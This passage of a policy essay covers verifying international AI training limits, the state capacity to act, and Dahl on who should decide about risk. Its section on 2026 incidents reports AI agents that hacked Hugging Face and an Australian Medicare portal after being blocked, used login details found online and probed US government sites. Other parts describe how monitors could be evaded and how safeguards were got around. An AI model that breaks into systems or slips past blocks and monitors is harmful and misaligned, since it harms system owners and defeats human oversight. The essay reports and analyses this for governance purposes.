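New START's limits, however, lapsed in 2026 even though American satellites could count Russian missiles as well as they could in 2011. The war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal had changed what each government wanted from a treaty.

The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with existing treaties doesn't show that a demanding one would hold, because states mostly sign agreements that require little more than they would have done anyway. The worst cheats in these cases, the Soviet Union, Iraq, North Korea and Syria, all badly wanted what they had promised to give up. None of the treaties required a great power to give up something it thought would decide its contest with a rival.

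A ban on superintelligence might require that, and good verification would then be necessary but perhaps not enough. However, the stakes could fall if leaders came to believe that they would probably lose control of a superintelligence built in secret. Winning by cheating would then be worth much less to them, as winning is to a developer in the earlier race model who stands to lose heavily in a disaster.

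### What inspectors would have to catch

A state could break a limit on AI training by using chips that inspectors don't know about, by doing secret work on known chips, or by lying about the work it reports. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a sensible cheat will choose the route inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would detect 95% of secret work in known data centres but only 40% of secret data centres, the cheat will build a secret data centre, and inspectors will have a 40% chance of catching it.

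They consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and describe six sets of methods for checking it, based on features inside chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each set might eventually be enough alone, but nobody has yet built or seriously tested many of the devices. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful that checks could start early. They agree that most of the technical methods need years of research, but think governments could make up for this by giving inspectors more access. That would bring back the problem of 1946, when the access inspectors needed would have revealed too much.

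### Locating the chips

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a training run can be spread over many buildings. Inspectors would count the chips already in use and install cameras to make sure none were removed. An enemy could use the resulting list to choose targets. But Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

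Timing a chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a 4-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. A cheat could delay the answer but not make it arrive sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and possible with existing technology, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. The method's weak point is that someone who extracted the key could make the chip seem to be somewhere else.

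Neither method finds chips that were smuggled before the count. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that outsiders could detect a hidden facility once it held about 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, but says that this figure comes from a single analysis and that it did not study concealment closely. At $30,000 a chip, the $160 million smuggling operation that Gomes describes would have involved about 5,300 chips, roughly half the number needed for detection.

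Better algorithms make this gap more dangerous. If they keep getting three times more efficient each year, a job that takes 10,000 chips today will take 100 in a little over four years, and inspectors will have to track even small groups of chips.

### Inspecting data centres

Governments could start inspecting data centres now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), although the work takes many people and leaves gaps between visits. Inspectors could count machines, check cables and look for hidden rooms, but they could not tell by looking at a chip whether it was training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspections would also reveal how the host builds its data centres.

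Inspectors could ask the host for a record of everything its chips had done and repeat random pieces of it. If 5% of the pieces were false and the inspectors repeated 60, the probability of picking at least one false piece would be 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95%. This would expose the cheating if false pieces always looked false when repeated. But honest AI computations don't always give exactly the same result twice, and a clever cheat might fake a record that passes the check.

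Repeating the work would also expose the model and its training data. To limit this, Baker and colleagues suggest repeating it on a small, jointly guarded group of computers. The inspecting side would supply and protect the chips, while the host would control the room and everything that left it, so inspectors would learn little more than "pass" or "fail". No two rival states have built such a group yet. They would need many more of them as algorithms improve and smaller data centres become dangerous.

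### Devices built into chips

The most direct evidence of what a chip does comes from the chip itself. Some advanced chips can already block unapproved firmware and run a program on encrypted data without showing the data to the machine's owner. In principle, such a chip could issue a signed certificate for each job, showing whether the job was lawful without revealing the model. A stricter version would block forbidden jobs or stop working unless it regularly received a new licence.

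Neither the United States nor China could safely trust these features yet. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official security rating. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and a competitor's products of this kind. Chinese officials would also have to trust chips that American companies designed. If the features had a hardware flaw, replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

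Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one alternative, a separate secure processor attached to an existing chip, could be ready in less than two years. With either approach, whoever controls the licences could also switch off a rival's computers, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Chips with built-in controls would remain effective as algorithms improve better than most verification methods would, because they could monitor small jobs as well as large ones. But old chips would not have the controls. With better algorithms, a stock of old chips too small to matter today could become enough for a forbidden project.

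### Watching networks and power

Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and limiting the connections between groups so tightly that they can serve users but can't train a large model together efficiently. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging what they have learned. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored in two bytes each, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes, whereas sending each of a thousand users 50 words a second takes well under a megabyte per second. Limiting the connections would need only minor changes to existing equipment and would not require inspectors to see any code. It would become less effective as developers learned to train with fewer exchanges, which they are already trying to do for commercial reasons.

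Inspectors could also record samples of the data that passes between chips and compare them with what the host says the chips are doing. This would reveal more than a connection limit, but a recorder that could read the traffic might also copy the model. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides agree on one open design, take random devices apart to check them, and keep the devices off the internet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes watching only the link between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would have far fewer devices to check.

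Power meters would expose less. During training, chips usually alternate between calculating and exchanging results, in a regular rhythm visible in their electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested whether a meter outside the chips could find training hidden among work for users. The method caught most hidden runs within a day. The most effective way of hiding training still escaped detection after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

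Those figures are encouraging, but if algorithms improve threefold each year, about seven months of progress would make up for the extra computing. The method also looks for training in which all the chips run in sync, so a cheater might evade it by training another way. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured an Nvidia H200 chip with special sensing equipment. Neither study comes close to a test in a foreign data centre whose owner wants to cheat.

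### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Governments can recruit foreign engineers as informants by offering them money and asylum, which requires no new technology. Informants can reveal hidden data centres, false records and the purpose of a project, which power meters cannot measure. Inspectors can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies. These methods can expose anything the informant knows, including lawful secrets. Baker and colleagues also worry that governments would abuse better lie detectors.

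Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective. The Soviet biological programme is a strong reason for doubt. It employed tens of thousands of people, yet it ran for about fifteen years under the treaty before an insider of Pasechnik's rank defected. Most workers knew only their own part, and talking to foreigners was extremely dangerous. An AI project might need far fewer people, and it will need fewer still as AI takes over more of the research, leaving fewer potential informants.

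Research into better algorithms can be done with few chips, so informants may be the best way to detect it when it is banned. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance with such a ban, but ranks them by informal judgement rather than tests.

### How much warning a government would get

Breakout would be much faster with AI than with nuclear weapons. Suppose a state leaves an agreement, takes back its chips and starts a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, a thousand times the upper limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. With the same assumptions about chip speed as in their treaty, the run would take this long:

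| Algorithmic progress since the agreement | With 100,000 H100s | With 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| Two years at threefold a year | 13 days | 129 days |
| Four years at threefold a year | 1.4 days | 14 days |

Nobody knows whether 10<sup>27</sup> calculations would produce anything decisive, and a ban on research should slow the progress in the lower rows. But after even one year of such progress, the run would take 39 days on 100,000 chips. If other governments need two months to notice the breakout, agree on what it means and act, that is too many chips to leave in working order.

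An agreement could lengthen the warning by lowering its limits as algorithms improve. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, suggest that experts regularly test how much computing a given level of ability requires and adjust the limits to match. But each reduction would bring more computers under inspection. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could keep a given level of ability out of reach forever. They see verification mainly as a way to watch the most advanced systems and gain time to prepare defences before others catch up.

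### A trial between rivals

Rival governments have tested verification together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty did not take effect for sixteen years, largely because Americans doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. Both ratified the treaty in 1990, with new rules for on-site measurements.

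The American and Chinese governments could use their AI dialogue to arrange something similar. Each would choose a commercial data centre with no military work and let the other install power meters and network monitors. The host's engineers would then hide forbidden training runs among ordinary jobs, and the visitors would try to find them. If the engineers hid 29 runs and the visitors found them all, the visitors could be 95% confident that their method catches at least 90% of such runs.

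They would also have to count false alarms. With daily checks at 500 data centres, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce five wrong accusations a day, and officials would soon ignore the alarms. Afterwards, the hosts should find out what else the visitors were able to learn, because neither side would accept a method that catches every cheat but also reveals the host's best models.

A host might save its best tricks for a real violation, so a good trial result would be less reassuring than it looked. Offering independent teams large rewards for fooling the monitors could partly make up for this. The trial also wouldn't show whether other governments would act on what inspectors found, or whether anyone could find a secret data centre, which would need a separate exercise.

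The outcome would still change the argument about treaties. If the visitors kept missing hidden runs in a building the host had opened to them, the two governments would have to take most of the chips out of service or rely on spies to verify a treaty. If the visitors found nearly all the hidden runs without learning much else, and the governments still refused to limit AI, critics of treaties could no longer blame verification. The obstacle would be that at least one government wanted to keep racing.

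## Whether governments can understand and act in time

All of the frameworks depend on adequate state capacity, meaning a government's ability to understand a problem, decide on a response and carry it out. A licensing agency has to judge safety cases, the leaders of a national project have to know when to stop, and under dispersed development the state has to pay for defences before an attack. Even a perfect inspection method would be little use to a government that could not interpret the results or decide how to respond.

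Governments sometimes fail to act because officials do not understand the danger. In other cases, officials understand it well enough but are unwilling to act because they would lose money, votes or a useful friendship. More experts and better reports can help officials understand a danger, but they may not persuade a government that prefers not to act.

### Why governments fail to act

The people who build a technology usually understand it better than the officials who oversee it. The American aviation regulator let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX airliner. During development, Boeing made an automatic control system on the plane far more powerful, and some of the responsible officials didn't know. That system contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

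In *The AI power paradox*, Bremmer and Suleyman (2023) argue that AI companies alone understand most of what they are building. They expected a handful of companies to determine the path of AI for at least the next few years, whatever governments did. Suleyman was running one of those companies at the time. Their claim about power has held up less well than their claim about knowledge, since American officials got Anthropic's newest models off the market within a day in June 2026. But a government can have the power to stop a model without knowing when it should.

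Politicians also face elections long before most preparations produce benefits. In 2006 California began buying mobile hospitals, ventilators and 50 million masks for a future pandemic. Five years later, during a budget crisis, it stopped paying to maintain the equipment, saving about $6 million a year. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar spent on preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

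An industry can also capture its regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict built into its duties, but ordinary friendships and job offers can have the same effect. In 2010 the Interior Department's inspector general reported that offshore oil platform inspectors at a Louisiana office had accepted hunting trips and sports tickets from companies. One inspected a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, and found no violations. AI companies can pay many times a government salary, so a government expert has an even stronger reason to please a possible future employer.

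Even when a government wants to act, many people may be able to block it. If a bill needs the approval of five bodies, and each independently has a 70% chance of agreeing, it will pass only about 17% of the time (0.7<sup>5</sup>). *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, notes that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. That count slightly understates how much Congress does, since it often packs many measures into one bill. Still, a bipartisan Senate bill to set up federal evaluations of AI models never had a serious chance, even though hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing.

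The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a government can easily change the course of a technology early on, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive. Around 1930, for example, chemists introduced CFCs as a safe replacement for refrigerants that poisoned people. Nobody suspected that CFCs damaged the ozone layer until 1974, when industry was making hundreds of thousands of tonnes a year.

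Lawmakers have already faced both halves of Collingridge's dilemma with AI, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to control once it is widely used. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it wrote rules for particular uses of AI and said almost nothing about general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, legislators had to add new rules for those models. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, which the governor vetoed, covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but Winter and Bullock are right that the threshold would soon have missed important models. Waiting also creates problems, because once hospitals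 and banks rely on an AI system, a government can't switch it off without doing harm.

In Collingridge's dilemma, nobody can know a technology's effects early on. Once the effects are known, changing the technology depends on whether governments are willing to make someone bear the expense.

### The "atomic secret"

After Hiroshima, many American leaders believed that they held an atomic secret which the Soviet Union would need many years to discover. Most of the basic physics had appeared in scientific journals before the war. In August 1945 the American government itself published a report describing the methods that had worked. Estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb varied enormously:

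| Who made the estimate | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science administrators | September 1944 | By about 1948 |
| The Franck Report, by scientists in the bomb project | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | 1945 | As late as 1965 |
| The Central Intelligence Agency | July 1948 and July 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

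The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. General Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, had assumed that Soviet industry was too backward to build one soon and that the Americans and British controlled most of the world's good uranium ore. The Soviets used poorer ore from their own territory and took more from Eastern Europe.

The scientists predicted the date of the Soviet test better than Groves because they knew that the main obstacle was engineering, which any large industrial country could eventually master. They were also a little lucky. If spying saved the Soviet programme one or two years, the test would otherwise have come in 1950 or 1951, later than the scientists expected but still far earlier than Groves had predicted.

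Secrecy also kept the American government ignorant about its own weapons. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed the country had 196 bombs, about 28 times the real number. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 when he learned how few bombs the country had.

American leaders could have judged the Soviet programme more accurately, since the Secretary of War had received Bush and Conant's estimate in 1944. But accurate forecasts have little effect if leaders don't trust the forecasters. After meeting Oppenheimer in October 1945, Truman called him a "cry-baby scientist". A better forecast might have made the American monopoly seem less worth protecting, though Stalin would still have wanted a bomb.

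American officials handled detection much better. In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, pressed for a system to detect foreign nuclear tests, although most forecasts suggested that there was plenty of time. Officials built it without waiting to agree on when the Soviets would have a bomb, so it was working by 3 September 1949, when an American aircraft over the North Pacific collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test. On 20 September, CIA analysts were still forecasting that the first Soviet bomb would come in mid-1953. Truman announced the test three days later.

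### Preparedness and performance in the pandemic

In October 2019 researchers at Johns Hopkins University, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit ranked 195 countries by how well prepared they were for an epidemic. COVID-19 tested the ranking within months. The death rates below are approximate and use each country's official count up to the end of 2021:

| Country | Rank in 2019 | Score out of 100 | Reported COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people |
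|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 83.5 | 250 |
| Britain | 2 | 77.9 | 220 |
| Canada | 5 | 75.3 | 80 |
| South Korea | 9 | 70.2 | 11 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 54.0 | 1 |
| Vietnam | 50 | 49.1 | 33 |

Early studies concluded that the preparedness rankings were useless, or even that better-prepared countries had done worse. These findings were partly misleading, because rich countries have more old people, whom the virus was far more likely to kill, and count deaths more completely. India reported about 480,000 COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, while the World Health Organization estimated 4.7 million more deaths than normal there.

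Jorge Ledesma and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems in *BMJ Global Health*. They used estimates of all deaths above the normal level and compared each country's total with what its age structure would predict. On this measure, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower death rates. But they found no such link using estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. So preparation probably helped on average, though the evidence depends on how researchers estimate unreported deaths.

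The United States still did badly after these corrections. Canada has an older population and also counts deaths well, yet its reported death rate was about a third of the American one. The rankings measured trust poorly, but a 2022 study of 177 countries in *The Lancet* found that people caught the virus less often where they trusted their government and one another. If trust was the cause, there would have been about 40% fewer infections had people in every country trusted one another at least as much as people in Denmark did.

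The American government also failed to use abilities it had. South Korean officials met test manufacturers on 27 January 2020 and approved the first commercial COVID-19 test on 4 February. They could move this quickly because South Korea had changed its law after mishandling an outbreak of another coronavirus in 2015. In early February the American disease control agency sent out test kits that many laboratories could not get to work, and regulators did not generally let laboratories use their own tests until 29 February. American officials knew about the virus by then, so they failed mainly in carrying out a response.

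President Trump also lacked the will to warn people, a problem that more scientific advice would not have solved. On 7 February he told the journalist Bob Woodward in a recorded interview that the virus was deadlier than a bad flu. In March he told Woodward that he liked to play it down.

The same government then helped produce vaccines at record speed. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine in December. The previous record was about four years, for mumps. Under Operation Warp Speed, announced in May, officials spent well over $10 billion on six vaccine candidates and paid for factories to start production before trials had finished. If each candidate had an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.7<sup>6</sup>, or 88%. The real chance was harder to calculate because all six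 targeted the same part of the virus.

Pfizer, which produced the first authorised vaccine, took no development money from the programme but had an advance order worth nearly $2 billion. Distribution went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million Americans by the end of December, but fewer than 3 million had received a dose by then.

Operation Warp Speed shows that a government with many veto points can act fast when it has money, a clear goal and years of earlier research to draw on. The government was also paying companies to do something they wanted to do. A government could probably fund AI defences in the same way. Making AI companies give up a profitable model would be harder, because they would have good reason to use every veto point to block the attempt.

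### Who noticed the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also probed several American government sites. Nothing suggests that a government noticed any of this first.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed | When officials learned of it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
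| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, which did not at first know whose agents were responsible | By 23 July | The White House monitored the incident |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI sent an email on 10 September | Took the portal offline, began a forensic investigation and set up a taskforce |
| American government sites | Summer 2026 | OpenAI and the research group Transluce | OpenAI says it notified the agencies, and made a public statement on 25 September | The Education Department checked its systems |

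Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to Geo News' *OpenAI and Hugging Face team up to fix security flaw* (2026). OpenAI wrote in its later technical report that it had worked out only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible. Two days after OpenAI's admission, the White House was monitoring events, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The FBI declined to comment, according to Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026). The voluntary White House Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission.

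In June, a reported weakness was enough for officials to act against Anthropic within a day. Their mild response to OpenAI in July may partly reflect a gap in the law, since export controls would have been a poor tool against a model that OpenAI was testing internally. But given how quickly officials acted in June, slow institutions are probably not the only reason.

### How the Australian warning got lost

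The Medicare breach is the best documented, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses them to reconstruct what happened. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. When the statistics portal blocked its requests, the agent hacked in and retrieved non-public files.

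OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Australian officials called the damage minor, so the delays did little harm this time. They would have mattered much more if the agent had stolen medical records or disabled a hospital. It took about 93 days for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office:

| Period | Days | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
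| 18 June to 12 August | 55 | OpenAI had not recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew but had not told the government |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | Officials found OpenAI's email and checked its claims |
| 15 to 19 September | 4 | The responsible agency had confirmed the weakness, but the prime minister's office did not know |

Nearly 60% of the delay therefore passed before OpenAI knew about the breach, which it found only after a review covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". This stage lasted at most 55 days, because OpenAI may have noticed the breach a little before 12 August. Australian officials were unaware of it throughout, because their own security systems had not alerted them.

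OpenAI chose to wait for the next 29 days, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports. Some checking was reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. It also emailed a public inbox for security tips. A minister admitted that staff checked it only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

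Officials acted quickly once they understood the problem, taking the portal offline on the day their testers confirmed the weakness. They were slower to tell one another. Australia had opened an AI Safety Institute earlier in the year without making sure that other agencies would contact it, and nobody did until 19 September, when a ministerial adviser suggested it because "we will get asked when they were advised".

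The first public account was also too reassuring. In September the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agent's contact with three other Australian sites appeared "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The November timeline describes a failed attempt to get non-public medical data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

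### Agents on American government sites

OpenAI said on 25 September that its agents had used public information from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission in unexpected ways. Transluce separately found a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack the site of the Education Department's civil rights office. The department found no sign of damage, according to Education Week's *OpenAI's Models Probed Websites of Department of Education, Other Agencies* (2026). CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* adds that the agents collected the census data using login details they had found online. That is more worrying than reading a public web page, even if the data was public.

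Transluce found some of its evidence on the open web and took it to OpenAI. Transluce also found suspicious activity on Justice Department sites and sites in five states, though it couldn't clearly trace all of this to OpenAI. Any government with a few capable investigators could have looked in the same places. Former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*).

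OpenAI told dozens of organisations that its agents might have affected their sites, and it expected its review to take months. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg point out in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that companies have largely not known in real time what their agents were doing. When companies did not know, they could not have told officials.

### What the UK AI Security Institute can test

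Britain has shown that a government can learn a great deal about AI if it pays for the expertise. Its AI Security Institute has roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and British governments have judged it partly by whether it recruits researchers from leading AI companies. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models. That month it reported that models' success rate on basic hacking tasks had risen from under 10% in 2023 to about 50%, and that in 2025 a model had for the first time completed a task that normally requires an expert with ten years of experience.

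The institute also tests safeguards. It had found a way around those of every system it examined, but this was getting harder. Its staff needed about ten minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get around those of a model released six months later.

Government testing can lead to quick repairs when a company cooperates. In 2025 the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that, combined with another attack, could have let someone take control of a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

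More than six months before the attack on Hugging Face, the institute's December report showed that AI was becoming good at hacking. But testing a model's abilities does not reveal what it is doing at a given time. The Medicare agent was an internal OpenAI model, so a test of public models before release could easily have missed it. To catch such an incident, government experts would need access to records of companies' internal runs and AI tools to search them, since no staff could read billions of records. Better monitoring of the government's own websites would also help and would not require a company's permission.

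### Building capacity before deciding on rules

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid strict rules for now and prepare to regulate well later. They make four assumptions: AI might transform society within ten years, nobody knows exactly how, a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and competent institutions take years to build. If all four are true, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will start too late.

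Winter and Bullock would begin with reports from companies, independent audits and protection for employees who reveal serious risks. A reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also want secure channels for sharing information with allies, better protection against theft, and a "reserve corps" of private experts for the government to call on in an emergency. Regulators, not legislators, would define which models count as frontier models, so that the definition could be updated quickly.

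The proposal is "radical" in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock argue that a measure with a 95% chance of being useless and a 5% chance of helping would justify almost any realistic cost. This is often true. If a stronger agency costs $10 billion over a decade and has a 5% chance of preventing a $1 trillion disaster, its expected benefit is $50 billion. But at a 0.5% chance, the expected benefit is only $5 billion, which is less than the agency costs. The argument is weaker when Winter and Bullock extend it to political effort, because a Congress that passes few laws can't put unlimited effort into every useful one.

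Their proposals, such as reporting deadlines, would do most to reduce governments' ignorance. If OpenAI had been required to report the Medicare breach within 72 hours of recording it, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days sooner. With a 15-day deadline, it would have heard 14 days sooner. Neither deadline would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. Shortening that period would require better monitoring inside companies.

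The plan is less useful to a government that lacks the will to act. A reader commenting in AI Frontiers objects that American agencies are now too politicised to build up expert staff, because the president can fire their leaders at will. To guard against the related danger of abuse, Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out wider emergency powers and suggest that officials use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. Leaving out those powers is sensible, but it means a well-informed agency might discover an urgent danger and lack the authority to stop it.

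Delay can also weaken the government's position. While the government studies the technology, companies grow richer and more customers come to depend on them, as Collingridge would have predicted. In an essay published in April 2026, two months before the Medicare breach, Winter and Bullock advise holding off on stronger rules. They accept that such rules may become necessary once transformative AI is close, so their advice depends on how much time is left.

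Other remedies use the companies' own knowledge. Bremmer and Suleyman would include AI companies in international summits and agreements, and create bodies that watch for threats to global stability, much as financial authorities watch for banking crises. This would better inform the discussions, but it would also give companies more chances to capture their regulators. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed licensing private regulators, which could pay competitive salaries and adapt quickly. Winter and Bullock observe that a competent public office would still have to choose these regulators and dismiss bad ones.

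Conditional rules might do more about weak will. *Radical Optionality* mentions them as "if-then commitments", under which lawmakers decide in advance what will happen if a particular danger appears. Under one such law, if government testers found that a model could break into a well-defended network without help, its developer would have to keep it off the internet until an independent team had approved the monitoring. Officials would not need to win a new political fight when the danger appeared, and the developer would know the consequences before it began training.

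Lawmakers could still choose the wrong trigger, so they would need an easy way to correct it. Countries faced a similar problem when they adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, because scientists were still unsure how badly CFCs were damaging the ozone layer. The treaty required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs by the end of the century, but it also required regular scientific reviews and let a two-thirds majority speed up the cuts without every country having to ratify the change. By 1992, members had agreed that rich countries would stop nearly all CFC production by 1996.

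## Whether leaders, experts or citizens should decide

Even when a government understands a dangerous technology, somebody has to decide how much risk to accept. Experts know the technology best, leaders can act fastest, and citizens bear the consequences. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the American political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether such decisions could be democratic at all.

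### Dahl's case against guardianship

Guardianship is rule by a small group who are supposed to be better qualified to decide than citizens are. Plato wanted philosophers to rule for this reason. In *Las armas nucleares*, a lecture adapted from his book, Dahl (1985) finds similar ideas in Confucius and in Lenin's view of the Communist Party. He thinks nuclear weapons are probably the best argument for guardianship, because few subjects are so complex and none could affect more people.

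The argument's first premise is that good decisions require both knowledge and virtue, by which Dahl means the ability and will to pursue the public good. Most citizens don't understand missiles or warning systems and have no time to learn. A few people understand them, or could with training. If those people also care about the public good, it seems reckless to let anyone else decide.

Dahl replies that technical knowledge cannot settle these questions, because they also require moral judgement. Leaders have to decide whether a nuclear war could ever be justified, whether they may threaten one to prevent one, when they would use the weapons, what they would target, and when surrender would be better than fighting on. An engineer can estimate how many people a strike would kill, but knows no more than anyone else about whether a government may kill them. Dahl suspects specialists may even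 be worse judges, because their work can dull their moral sense.

Supporters of guardianship could look for people with both technical and moral knowledge. Dahl doubts that such people exist, since experts master one subject by neglecting others. He suggests asking anyone who claims such broad wisdom to propose policies in a dozen fields, and letting specialists in each field judge the answers.

Experts also make mistakes in their own fields. American planners put several warheads on each missile despite critics' warnings that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the North American air defence warning centre had no reliable emergency power supply.

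Dahl's most original argument concerns risk. Suppose a new flu would kill 600 people if nothing were done. One programme would certainly save 200 of them, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 on average. Most people choose the certain programme, but when researchers describe the same options by the number of deaths, most choose the gamble. Sophisticated people switch as often as others do.

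He then imagines two nuclear strategies. The safer-looking one makes war unlikely, but a war would kill almost everyone in the country. The other makes war more likely, but a war would kill only a quarter of the population. If the chances of war were 2% and 8%, the expected loss would be about 2% of the population in both cases (0.02 × 100% and 0.08 × 25%). Experts could improve these estimates, but they could not use their expertise to determine which gamble the country should take.

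This is a good argument against letting experts decide alone, but it doesn't show that citizens would decide better, since they are just as easily swayed by how a risk is described. Dahl therefore also argues from what happens when rulers are wrong or selfish. Authoritarian rulers hear distorted information from frightened subordinates, and nobody has found a reliable way to choose guardians or remove bad ones. He considers an imperfect democracy a misfortune and an imperfect authoritarian government an abomination. Even perfect guardians would deny everyone else the freedom to help make the laws they live under.

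### Delegating a decision and giving it up

Citizens in a democracy let other people make most decisions for them, much as a patient lets a surgeon operate but can still ask questions, get a second opinion or refuse. Dahl calls this delegation. If people know too little to judge the terms on which they can safely delegate a decision, he thinks they have "alienated" their authority, or given it up. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* quotes his conclusion that Americans had handed nuclear decisions to a small group and might be unable to recapture a control "that in fact we have never had".

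Voters can let a regulator judge an AI safety case that they don't understand themselves. But they need published reasons for its decisions, rivals who can criticise those reasons, and a legislature that can change the rules or dismiss the people in charge. Without these, an election every few years does little to control the regulator.

Dahl wanted citizens to become competent enough to delegate safely. In *Sketches for a Democratic Utopia* (1987), he proposes a "minipopulus" of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens. They would spend a year on one issue, meeting remotely and getting advice from scholars, and then rank the available policies. They could not make laws, but officials who disagreed with them would have to explain why. Equality by Lot (2014), a website about choosing officials by lottery, notes that he made similar proposals in 1970 and returned to the idea in 1989.

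A larger random group of citizens usually reflects the public more accurately. In a group of a thousand, the share who favour a policy will usually be within about 3 percentage points of the share of the whole public who would favour it after the same preparation. In a group of a hundred, the margin is about 10 points. Both figures assume that everyone invited agrees to serve, but people who accept are often more interested in politics than those who refuse.

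The scholars advising a minipopulus would have a lot of influence over what its members learned. Dahl wanted professional associations, not the government, to appoint them, but he admitted he worried that this would bring back guardianship in disguise. Letting opposing sides choose some of the advisers would reduce that danger. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a government would not show its war plans to a thousand randomly chosen people. A year of deliberation is also far too long in an emergency, so a minipopulus would be most useful for setting rules beforehand.

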